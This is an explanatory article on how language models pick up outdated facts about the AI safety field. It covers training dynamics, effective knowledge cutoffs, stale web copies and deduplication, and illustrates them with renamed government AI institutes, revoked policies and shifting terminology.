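# How language models learn outdated facts about the AI safety field

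## How a language model comes to hold a fact about the world

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a piece of text continues. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people ask them about the AI safety field. The field consists of the organisations, people, policies, research programmes and arguments concerned with preventing harm from advanced AI. A model's information about the field comes mostly from web pages written over many years. Some statements on those pages were true when written but are now outdated. For example, a page may name a director who has since left, or describe a policy that a company has since withdrawn. Models can repeat such statements as if they were still true.

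### From web page to answer

Before training, software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a document, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The training program then computes a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. The penalty is close to zero when p is close to 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. The program then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections in its network, in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller. It makes the same kind of adjustment whether the text is true or false.

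The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides training into two main stages. In pretraining, developers train a model on an enormous body of text for weeks or months. This produces a base model, which continues documents. In post-training, which is shorter, they train the base model further on chosen examples (fine-tuning) and reward or penalise its outputs (reinforcement learning) to make it an assistant that answers questions.

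Suppose that Ana Ruiz ran the Quillon Institute, a small fictional AI safety organisation, from 2017 until January 2026, when Tom Berg took over. In 2019 a news site published the sentence "The director of the Quillon Institute is Ana Ruiz." That page enters a model's training data only if a crawler collects it and the developer's filters keep it. According to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a developer's technical report on its own model, more than 60% of the web pages that helped with the developer's factual test questions were missing from the final training corpus, because the initial choice of sources had left them out or later filters had discarded them.

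If the page survives, training on it makes "Ana" slightly more probable after "The director of the Quillon Institute is". Chang, Park and colleagues found in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) that each encounter raises a fact's probability by a step, but forgetting during later training reduces the gain. The fact therefore has to recur often enough for the gains to exceed the losses. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) describes a controlled test in which invented facts appeared at different rates in small models' pretraining data. The models' accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures. On such a curve, going from 10 mentions to 100 helps about as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

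Varied wording also helps a model learn a fact. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) cites an experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li in which paraphrases of the training text raised the share of biographical facts that a model memorised from 9.7% to 96.6%. Nine years of interviews, conference programmes and news stories mention Ruiz many times and in varied wording.

A small institute is still at a disadvantage against a famous one. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, had 38 models list scholarly references on 24 topics and checked almost 9,000 of them. The quality of recall followed an S-shaped curve,

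quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ),

where P is the number of parameters (roughly, the weights), S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the Greek letters are fitted constants. Size and coverage together explained 60% of the variation across 16 models. The study measured references to academic papers, so its extension to the staff and policies of AI safety organisations is an inference, though a natural one: a model should recall a thinly covered body less well than a famous one.

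*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) summarises the standard account of how a language model recalls a fact. The account treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as Quillon Institute, director and Ana Ruiz. When a user asks who directs the institute, the network first adds attributes to its internal representation of the subject. It then carries information about the relation to the last position in the prompt, where it extracts the attribute that fits, here the director's name.

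That account assumes one object for each subject and relation. Niwa and colleagues studied facts whose object changes over time. For example, "Cristiano Ronaldo played for" should continue with Real Madrid for 2010 and Juventus for 2020. In four models with downloadable weights, they copied the internal state at the subject's name from a prompt with one year into the same prompt with another year. This raised the score of the answer for the first year, lowered the score of the answer for the second and barely changed the scores of answers for other years. The same weights can therefore hold both an old and a new object, and a date cue (words in the prompt that specify the time asked about) can select between them. The experiment included only facts for which the model already gave different correct answers for at least two years, so it doesn't show how often models make this selection.

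Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its weights alone, without search or supplied documents. The weights also contain facts that the model cannot always recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to the missing words, either alone or followed by a direct question. It counted a fact as known only if the model could also answer four differently phrased questions, two of which gave the object and asked for the subject. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts, but could not recall 25–33% of them without "thinking" (generating intermediate steps before the answer). The study used facts that do not change, so its percentages do not measure recall of outdated ones, but they do show that a model's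 failure to state a fact is weak evidence that its weights lack it.

Language models learn most of the facts stored in their parameters during pretraining. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* cites Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that adding questions and answers about some facts during pretraining improved memorisation of others, while adding them during later instruction training did not. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* cites earlier research which found that models learn unfamiliar facts slowly during fine-tuning, and that intensive training on new facts can make them fabricate more.

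### Why 2019 and 2026 look alike

The model usually gets the sentence from the 2019 news story without the date that a person would see at the top of the page. Web text comes from many points in time, generally "without any explicit temporal grounding" (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, *Set the Clock*, 2024). According to *TiMoE* (2025), standard pretraining merges the text of all periods indiscriminately into a single model.

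Suppose the corpus contains 90 pages with the sentence "The director of the Quillon Institute is Ana Ruiz" and 10 newer pages with the same sentence about Tom Berg. The two sentences are identical up to the name. If the model gives Ruiz probability q and Berg 1 − q, its average penalty is −0.9 log q − 0.1 log(1 − q), which is smallest at q = 0.9. The best prediction therefore matches the proportions in the corpus, regardless of which pages are newer. On real pages, the surrounding text often hints at when it was written, so a large model can learn some of the chronology, but the training objective doesn't require it to give the latest answer by default.

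Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) named this problem averaging in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*: conflicting statements can leave the model with low confidence in every correct answer. They trained two copies of a model on the same news articles from 2010 to 2018, one on plain text and the other with a prefix such as "year: 2014" before each example. They then tested both on statements whose answers change with time, using F1, which measures word overlap with the right answer on a scale to 100. The dated copy scored 29.6 against 28.1 for the years covered by training, and 22.2 against 19.8 for the two years after. The gain is modest, especially since the plain copy also had no year in the test questions. Compared with models trained on one year each, the plain copy did better on answers that stay valid for a long time and worse on those that last less than five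 years. Directors' terms and versions of company policies often last less than five years.

Developers could attach a date to every training document, but they would need reliable dates. A crawler records when it fetched a page, which may be years after someone wrote it. Anthropic (2026), in a summary of the training data for its model Claude Opus 5, says its crawler collected data from March 2024 to July 2026. That crawler could have fetched a page in 2025 that was written in 2019.

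Catalogue dates and years mentioned in a text can also mislead about when a document was published. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) assembled a corpus of Polish print from before 1919. The catalogue's date field had failed to flag 13 scans from lending collections, which hold modern editions. Text recognition had turned 1289 into 1989 in an old encyclopedia, and a genuine document from 1908 mentioned 1968 because a loan ran until then. Scanned print is harder to date than web pages, which often include a publication date, but mentions of future years can mislead on the web too. For example, a 2019 policy paper with targets for 2026 mentions 2026 many times.

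### Cutoffs and retrieval

A model's stated cutoff is the date on which its developer says the training data end. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The comparison table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives the same model a "reliable knowledge cutoff" five months earlier, in February 2025, and Anthropic defines this as "the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable". Anthropic thus acknowledges that a model's knowledge thins out before its training data end. Researchers who test models subject by subject often find a still earlier date, called the effective cutoff. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Models overview* listed a cutoff of June 2026 for every model in its current line-up, so even those models lacked information from the second half of the year.

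Temporal misalignment is the gap between when a model's training text was written and when people use or test the model. It starts on the day the model is released and grows until the model is retired.

Retrieval supplies a model with facts through the prompt rather than the weights. At answer time, a system searches the web or its own document store and adds the documents it finds to the prompt, where the model can use them like any text a user had typed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists access to databases of recent facts among the ways developers keep a system current without repeating pretraining. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* describes deliberately keeping broad knowledge in the weights and using search for rare facts and recent information. On short factual questions, the developer's smaller model with search clearly beat its larger one.

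Developers also write recent facts into the prompt by hand. Simon Willison's weblog (2026) reproduces part of the standing instructions for Claude Opus 5. The instructions say that Anthropic suspended access to two of its models on June 12, 2026 to comply with US export controls and restored it on July 1. They also say that Claude knows of these events "only from this notice".

### Outdated, fabricated, never true, unknown

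A model's answer about the Quillon Institute can be wrong without being outdated. Suppose that in December 2026 a user questions a model that has a mid-2025 training cutoff and no retrieval.

| Case | Answer | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated fact | "The director is Ana Ruiz." | Pages that were correct until January 2026 |
| Fabrication | "The director is Maria Keller," who never held the post | No page; the name merely fits the pattern |
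| Never true | "The institute belongs to a defence ministry." | A blog post that was wrong on the day it appeared |
| Ignorance of a new event | "I have no information about a change of director in 2026." | No page on the subject before the cutoff |

The last answer contains no error. A gap in a model's knowledge does harm when the answer gives no sign of it. A model trained on no text about Berg will usually name Ruiz, and a reader can't tell that answer from one given by a model that was trained on text about both and produced the older name.

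*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) uses dated records to classify wrong answers more finely. In its example, a model is asked in 2026 who coaches a team. The coach was A until 2020, B until 2023 and C from then on. For a model with a 2022 cutoff, this is a drifted fact, meaning that the correct answer has changed since the cutoff. If the model names B, its answer was right when its data ended. If it names A, its answer was already two years out of date by then, so the cutoff alone cannot explain the error. A name that appears nowhere in the record is a fabrication, which the paper calls a confabulation. For a model with a 2024 cutoff, the fact has not drifted, because C was already the coach, and both A and B are plain mistakes about the past.

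Outdated names and fabricated ones also differ in the network's internal activations. Elbadry and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of six models to distinguish names that predate the cutoff period from names outside the record. It scored between 0.89 and 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. They acknowledge that some of the supposed fabrications may be real office-holders whom the record omits. Their questions concerned heads of government, coaches, chairs and company owners, and nobody has shown that the same classifier works on facts about AI safety.

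### The first measurements

Two studies from 2021 drew researchers' attention to temporal misalignment. They are now of historical interest, because their models were tiny by today's standards and neither study tested facts about AI safety. Later sections cover the current evidence.

In *Mind the Gap* (2021), Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues trained one model on text up to September 2017 and another on the same amount of text, including some from 2018 and 2019. They then tested both on documents from those last two years, measuring perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The model trained only on the earlier text had 6% higher perplexity on one collection of news, 8% higher on scientific abstracts and 16% higher on a larger news collection. The gap widened as the test documents moved further from 2017, and it widened at the same rate for a model 60% larger.

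The models also had to name who held various government offices in 2019, and their accuracy fell steeply the earlier their training text ended. But when the prompt included a news article and the questions were about its contents, a model with text up to the end of 2008 did exactly as well on questions from 2009 as a model with another year of data. This result anticipated the case for retrieval, which adds relevant documents to a model's prompt.

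Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, studied eight practical tasks instead of word prediction. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on text from one period and tested it on text from another. A classifier trained on tweets from 2015 to guess a US politician's party scored 91 on tweets from that year and 48 on tweets from 2020. A classifier that guessed the star rating of a restaurant review lost about a point over five years.

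A classifier trained on tweets from 2020 also did poorly on older ones, scoring only 46 on tweets from 2015. Outdated facts cannot explain all of this loss, because the task itself had changed. Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and by 2020 the ratio had reversed. Further pretraining on text from the same period as the test tweets recovered little of the loss, while new labelled examples from that period recovered far more.

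## Which facts about AI safety go out of date

Four dates decide whether a statement is an outdated fact. Suppose a state of affairs holds from time a until time b. Someone describes it in the present tense at time w, and someone else reads the description at time r. The description is outdated when

a ≤ w < b ≤ r.

Ana Ruiz was at the Quillon Institute from 2017 to January 2026. The 2019 news story that calls her its director was correct when it was written, but it is outdated for anyone who reads it in December 2026. A story published in March 2026 that still called her director would have been wrong from the start.

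A person's job usually has clear start and end dates. These dates are harder to find for names, laws, research aims and the meanings of words, and an argument may not have them at all.

### The British and American institutes

The UK government launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to study the risks of advanced AI and test new models. The US government created a counterpart at about the same time. The British institute has since changed its name once and the American one twice.

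Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, announced on February 14, 2025, that the country's AI Safety Institute was becoming the AI Security Institute (UK government, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*). Both names shorten to AISI, so readers can't tell from the acronym alone which one a text means.

The American institute belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, "re-established" it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to a note that NIST has added to the top of its November 2024 announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. By late November 2026 NIST was using a third name, which is the title of its page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for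 Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The "AI" in that acronym stands for "Advancing Innovation".

| Date | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | The government launches the AI Safety Institute (AISI) | The government creates the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) |
| February 2025 | The institute becomes the AI Security Institute (still AISI) | |
| June 2025 | | The institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
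| July 2026 | The government moves the institute to the Cabinet Office | |
| By late November 2026 | | NIST calls the centre CAISSI |

A model whose training data end in July 2025 could have correctly learned that CAISI replaced the US AI Safety Institute. If it were asked in December 2026, it would still give that name, which would be outdated, and the many articles explaining the 2025 change would support its answer.

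NIST's own website mixes the names. One list of news items there contains all three names of the American body and both names of the British one, and the CAISSI page links to a "CAISI Assessment" of a Chinese model. An earlier version of the CAISSI page's opening sentence appears on *National Institute of Standards and Technology*, a Purdue University page about the university's partners. In that version, the centre helps industry to test "commercial AI systems", which NIST has since changed to "commercial SI systems".

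An international network of such institutes has also dropped the word "safety" from its name, as the other two bodies did. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. A more recent item in NIST's list calls it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science.

### Does a new name make the old one false?

The sentence "The AI Safety Institute tests advanced models for the British government" uses an outdated name, but it identifies the right organisation and describes it correctly. "Britain's institute is called the AI Safety Institute" is an outdated claim because it is about the name itself. A historian writing in 2026 can still say that the AI Safety Institute tested a model in 2024, since that was its name then.

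Claims about what the institute does are harder to check. Kyle said in the announcement that its work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had concentrated on security from the start. But the same announcement added a team on criminal misuse of AI and ruled out work on bias and freedom of speech. In a letter to a parliamentary committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) left bias to other programmes in his department. He also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any source, open or closed. A 2024 page listing the institute's concerns is therefore still correct if it includes biological weapons, but out of date if it includes bias. Neither can be worked out from the new name, so each claim about the institute's work has to be checked separately.

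It is less clear that the American body stayed the same, because "re-established" could describe a new organisation or a renamed one. The taskforce that the US AI Safety Institute set up in November 2024 to test AI models for national security risks is evidence of continuity. It carried on under CAISI and had members from more than ten agencies by May 2026.

The aims moved further. In a presentation of March 2026, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI:

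- the adoption of AI throughout the US economy
- international conditions that favour American AI
- competition with China
- secure deployment
- the protection of American AI from adversaries

The 2024 announcement cited both public safety and national security as reasons for the taskforce's work. It is reasonable to treat the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI and CAISSI as one body when telling its history, but a mistake to use a 2024 description of its purpose for 2026.

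### Closed bodies, moved bodies and departed staff

When an organisation or team closes, some questions about it may no longer have a current answer. The University of Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute, a centre for research on risks to humanity's long-term future, in April 2024. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people, in May 2024. A user who asks who leads either one assumes that it still exists, and a correct reply has to say that it doesn't. A reply about a renamed organisation only has to give the new name. The closure of the institute doesn't affect statements about what its researchers published in 2018.

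When one organisation is abolished, statements about another can also become outdated. Until July 2026, the AI Security Institute was part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. According to *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a Cabinet Office fact sheet of July 22, the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, distributed the department's functions among other departments and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office. The institute kept its name, but every present-tense sentence that placed it in its old department became outdated.

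For example, the AI Security Institute's directors published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) on the institute's website on November 30, 2026. The footer beneath it still describes the institute as a research organisation within its old department, four months after the institute moved. Someone presumably wrote the footer while it was true, and the site has reused it since. Going by the page's date, the description was false from the day it appeared. Calling it an outdated fact explains the error better, but a reader who has only the page can't tell when the footer was written.

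Staff changes are the simplest kind, though they seldom just replace one name with another. Jade Leung was the AI Security Institute's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI until the end of September 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would give up both full-time roles and become the institute's vice-chair. After the change, it is still true that she works on AI security for the British government, but no longer true that she is the institute's chief technology officer. The announcement named no successor as adviser, so for a time the correct answer to "Who advises the Prime Minister on AI?" may have been that nobody held the post.

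### Laws, promises and research aims

President Joe Biden signed the main US executive order on AI, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), in October 2023. One of its principles was that AI must be safe and secure, which required standardised evaluations of AI systems. Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office, and three days later signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025).

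GovTech reported that the order replacing Biden's AI policy gave the White House 60 days to revise two memoranda that depended on that policy. The memoranda told federal agencies how to manage the risks of AI and how to buy it. Statements about them could therefore remain true for some weeks after statements about Biden's order became outdated in January 2025.

A model that has learned of the revocation can still have an outdated picture of US policy. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed another order on advanced AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). According to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), the government now asks for a month of access to advanced models before their release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. An article that reported the 90 days as part of the draft is still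 accurate, but one that presented them as the coming law made a wrong forecast, so its claim about the law was never true.

Company policies also change piecemeal. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reorganised the document around five values and retired much of the detailed guidance on style. A page that quotes the older version may cite a rule that OpenAI dropped or one it kept, so the date of the new version alone doesn't show which quotations are outdated.

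Promises need more care, because making a promise and keeping it are separate facts. In July 2023 OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. It disbanded the team ten months later. It is still true that OpenAI made the promise. The claim that OpenAI has a team entitled to a fifth of its computing power was true for ten months and is now outdated. The promise was never enough evidence that the team received the computing power, so a model that treats the promise as proof of delivery makes an error that has nothing to do with the age of its sources.

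Research groups rarely announce when they give up an aim. *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), a post by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, is an unusually clear exception. His team, which studies the internal workings of neural networks, has moved away from trying to explain them completely and towards safety work that can produce results within 18 months. Older pages that give complete explanation as the team's main goal are now outdated, but the change doesn't affect whether the results the team published while pursuing that goal are true.

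### "Super intelligence"

Sometimes the terminology changes while the facts stay the same. In the AI safety field, "superintelligence" has long meant a hypothetical intellect that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every area. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order directing federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, where they used to write "artificial intelligence".

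The order covers letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. It exempts existing rules, contracts and grants. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes the new term's definition, which only refers to the definition of artificial intelligence already in US law. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, including email spam filters.

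The White House justifies the change to "super intelligence" by arguing that the term "artificial intelligence" is out of date. John McCarthy used the older term in a 1955 proposal for a research workshop, and the administration argues that today's systems far exceed what people had in mind then. But the new term applies to weak systems as much as to strong ones, so it doesn't mark the progress that is supposed to justify it. Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reports that some experts consider the new term "more aspirational than accurate". Croxton (2026), in *Super Intelligence*, pointed out that it was already a term of art.

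Two meanings are now in use at once, and texts from either side of September 2026 are easy to misread:

- "Nobody has built a superintelligence," in an article from 2023, used the older sense and was true in it. The order didn't make the sentence false. A reader who applies the government's definition has misunderstood it.
- NSF's *Super Intelligence*, a page of the National Science Foundation, calls the agency a major funder of "SI research". A model trained mostly on older text could take this to mean research on machines that surpass people.
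- Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress in December 2026 to ban superintelligence, as Giella reported. In the government's sense he would have been asking for a ban on spam filters.

Agencies have also used the new term for things that predate it. *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, a government website, dates "The American SI Stack" to July 23, 2025, more than a year before the order. It also counts "executive orders on Super Intelligence" from January 2025 onwards, although that January's order has "Artificial Intelligence" in its title. A reader who knows only the older sense could conclude that the United States had a programme to export superhuman machines in 2025. NIST's general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), has a publication date of June 2017 in its metadata, but it was last modified the day after Trump signed the order. Someone who trusted the publication date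 would think that NIST had been working on super intelligence since 2017.

The old term is still used outside the executive branch. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", and Representative Ted Lieu expects Congress to do the same. Federal agencies also vary in their usage. Giella found a State Department page that calls an initiative its main effort on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. In contrast, Dinner (2026) reports in *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* that NASA's leadership pressed staff to speed up the change.

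A model can therefore use the term "artificial intelligence" without being outdated, but it is outdated if it has no information about the federal usage. The usage may change again. The order gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a definition for Congress and to consider whether it should replace the statutory one.

### Sentences with and without a date

Many of these errors would disappear if writers put the date inside the sentence. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it test their models. Compare two ways of recording this:

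1. "In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic."
2. "The US AI Safety Institute has testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic."

The first sentence will still be true in 2040, because it describes an event and nothing that happens later can change whether the event took place. Its truth doesn't depend on the reading time r, but the second sentence's does. The subject of the second sentence was renamed CAISI in June 2025. By early June 2026, CAISI had renegotiated its earlier agreements and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The second sentence therefore uses an old name, describes terms that no longer apply, and omits three companies.

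Adding a date to a sentence keeps it accurate, but readers may still infer something outdated from it. Someone who reads the first sentence in 2026 will probably assume the agreements still have their original terms. A model can make the same mistake if it recalls a fact and its date correctly but uses the fact to answer a question about the present.

The meaning of words such as "today" and "recently" depends on a date printed elsewhere in the document. The British press release of 2025 says that security will be a founding principle "from today (Friday 14 February)", and gives the year only in a separate line at the foot of the page. Kyle's letter mentions a clear rise in dangerous AI capabilities over "the past 18 months", which means from about August 2023 to February 2025. If software removes the date line from either document, the remaining text will seem current whenever someone reads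 it.

One remedy is to add a dated note to the old text, as NIST did with its announcement of the 2024 taskforce. The agency left the original text unchanged, including the word "Today", and put the note about CAISI above it with the dates June 2025 and May 2026. Anyone who reads the two together gets accurate information.

### When is an argument outdated?

An argument consists of premises and a conclusion, and it is sound if the premises are true and the conclusion follows from them. Suppose the Quillon Institute published this one in 2019:

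1. An AI program could make an unskilled person a dangerous hacker only if it could write working software on request.
2. No AI program can do that.
3. So AI cannot make an unskilled person a dangerous hacker.

People might call this argument outdated because its author has dropped it, a critic has refuted it, or one of its premises has stopped being true. Only the last reason fits the definition of an outdated fact.

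Suppose that in 2021, after a change of director, the Quillon Institute withdrew its argument that AI cannot make unskilled people into dangerous hackers. A model that still says the institute argues this would be out of date, even though the withdrawal made the argument no better or worse. An author can also keep repeating an argument long after events have made it outdated. A model's claim about who holds a view can therefore go out of date at a different time from its claim about whether the view is right.

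Suppose a critic attacked the first premise in 2020 by arguing that a program that only explained other people's hacking tools would already make an unskilled person dangerous. If the critic is right, the premise was also false in 2019, so the argument belongs with statements that were wrong from the start.

Researchers call refuted arguments outdated in everyday speech because a careful reader could reasonably have accepted them before the refutation, and each may have been the best case anyone had made at the time. But adding a date such as "in 2019" only corrects an argument whose premise has expired, by making it an accurate account of the past. It doesn't correct a refuted argument, which was already wrong at that date.

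Only the second premise is out of date. In 2019 no AI program could write useful software from a plain request, but many can now. CAISSI's tasks include testing commercial systems for cybersecurity risks. The argument therefore no longer supports its conclusion, though the conclusion may still be true for other reasons, for example because defenders have the same programs. A model that has learned of the new capability should stop giving the old reason. Whether it should also change its assessment of the risk depends on the other reasons.

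Claims about what AI "cannot" do are hard to classify because "cannot" can mean "not yet" or "never". "No AI program can write working software yet" was true in 2019 and is now outdated. "No AI program will ever write working software" was already false in 2019, although nobody could have proved it then. Authors often wrote "AI cannot write software" without saying which they meant. A model that repeats that sentence today is wrong under either meaning, but the error comes from the age of the text only under the first.

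Statements about uncertainty can also go out of date. In February 2025, Kyle wrote that "we do not yet know the full extent" of the risks that come from AI models themselves rather than from people who misuse them. He based this on that year's *International AI Safety Report*, which had raised such risks as a possibility. A statement like Kyle's becomes outdated once somebody finds out the full extent. Claims that something is possible can become outdated without becoming false. If a model causes serious harm on its own, "models might cause harm on their own" will still be true, but it will greatly understate what people know, and checking only for false statements won't catch it.

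## Why a model's knowledge is older than its stated cutoff

Most of a model's training text is older than its stated cutoff, some of it by decades. A model with a June 2026 cutoff can therefore match the web of several years earlier better than the web of June 2026. A model's effective cutoff for a subject is the date that its knowledge of the subject matches best.

### Finding the version a model knows best

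Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, estimated effective cutoffs by testing models on successive versions of the same web pages. They took about 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia pages and collected each one as it stood in every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured each model's perplexity, or how much a text surprises it, on the first 512 tokens of every version. For a text of N tokens,

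perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token, given the tokens before it. A model that gave every token a probability of one tenth would have a perplexity of 10.

If the training data contain the 2019 version of a page many times and the 2023 version once, the model will usually predict the 2019 wording better and so have lower perplexity on it. For each month, Cheng and colleagues dropped the highest and lowest 2.5% of the perplexity measurements and averaged the rest. The month with the lowest average was the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

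The method gave the expected result for GPT-J, GPT-Neo and Pythia, open models trained on a public collection of text called the Pile. The Pile includes three copies of Wikipedia as of March 2020, and all three models had their lowest perplexity around that month. Newer models had their lowest perplexity on versions of Wikipedia that were years older than their cutoffs. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues repeated the test on five more recent models in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) and found gaps of three to five years. The dates below come from their paper.

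| Model | Training data end | Best-fitting version of Wikipedia | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | September 2020 | March 2020 | 6 |
| Falcon-RW 7B | Early 2023 | January 2020 | 36–37 |
| OLMo 7B | Early 2023 | Early 2020 | 36 |
| RedPajama 7B | June 2023 | June 2019 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | May 2019 | 55 |
| OLMo 2 7B | December 2023 | September 2018 | 63 |

A gap of 63 months means that OLMo 2 predicts the Wikipedia of September 2018 slightly better than the Wikipedia of any other month, though the model may still contain later material. The lowest point is often shallow, and Cheng and colleagues advise reading it as a spread of dates. Two sizes of Llama 3.2 with the same stated cutoff got estimated dates 18 months apart. Their collection of Wikipedia page versions ends in April 2023, so a test on it can't return a later date for any model.

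For the same reasons, the method is poor at estimating when the training data end. It missed that date by 2.7 years on average across 13 models, while an estimate based on verb tenses came within about ten months. Perplexity also depends on writing style. According to *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026), the length, grammar and topics of web documents all change over the years, so a model may fit text from 2019 partly because of how people wrote then.

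The test requires the model's probability for every token, which companies rarely release for their commercial models, but *LLMLagBench* (2025) reports gaps for several of those models too. No study in this group looked specifically at AI safety. The most edited Wikipedia pages are about subjects such as football clubs, actors and dynasties, and a model's effective cutoff could be earlier or later for AI safety organisations than for those subjects.

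### Old pages inside new crawls

Cheng and colleagues then searched nearly four trillion tokens of public training data for copies of their Wikipedia pages. They counted a document as a copy if its text differed from some monthly version by less than a fifth, and assigned it to the month it resembled most. Although RedPajama's developers had added a complete Wikipedia from March 2023, more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's training data were versions from before 2023. The model's perplexity was lowest on versions from mid-2019, around the date of most of the copies in its training data.

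Most of those older versions came from Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes regular snapshots of the web. *Krutrim LLM* (2024) puts a typical snapshot at about 3 billion pages, about 2 billion of which had already appeared in earlier snapshots. A snapshot from 2023 therefore consists largely of pages that were online before 2023, many of them unchanged.

Other websites also copy Wikipedia articles and don't update the copies. The developers of Falcon-RW removed Wikipedia's own site from their corpus, but Cheng and colleagues still found Wikipedia articles in it, taken from other sites. The model fitted the January 2020 version of Wikipedia best.

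*Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), from the OLMo developer Ai2, explains that this check was possible only because some developers publish their training data. Cheng and colleagues also ran the perplexity test on Mistral and Llama 2 and got early dates for Wikipedia too, but they could not count the pages behind the result because those models' training data are secret.

Quality filters do little to remove outdated documents. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how Ai2 cut 252.6 billion crawled documents to 38.7 billion by removing, for example, very short, very long and repetitive ones. A 2019 interview with Ana Ruiz as director of the Quillon Institute would pass such filters as easily in a 2026 crawl as in a 2019 one, even if she had since left the job.

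### Copies that deduplication misses

Deduplication is the removal of repeated text from a corpus. Developers do it to save computing time and to stop models from memorising passages, and it ought to remove most of the surplus old copies. Cheng and colleagues found many that had survived:

- Falcon-RW's corpus contained two versions of the article on the Qing dynasty in which a long passage differed only in its footnote numbers.
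- C4, a widely used corpus from a 2019 crawl, contained the article on Natalie Portman twice, with different line breaks.
- RedPajama's corpus contained the same text about Adam Sandler ten times, although its developers had removed repeated paragraphs.

Developers deliberately leave some repetition in training data because removing it can make models worse. The developers of FineWeb, a large corpus made from Common Crawl, removed near-copies within each snapshot but not between snapshots. A page that stays online can therefore enter such a corpus once for every snapshot that includes it. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that also keeping only one document per web address removed 71.5% of the tokens, and that models trained on the remainder did consistently worse.

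Other developers have removed near-copies across web snapshots from different dates. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes keeping only the most recently crawled page in each set of near-copies, which left fewer than 20% of the pages from around 2020.

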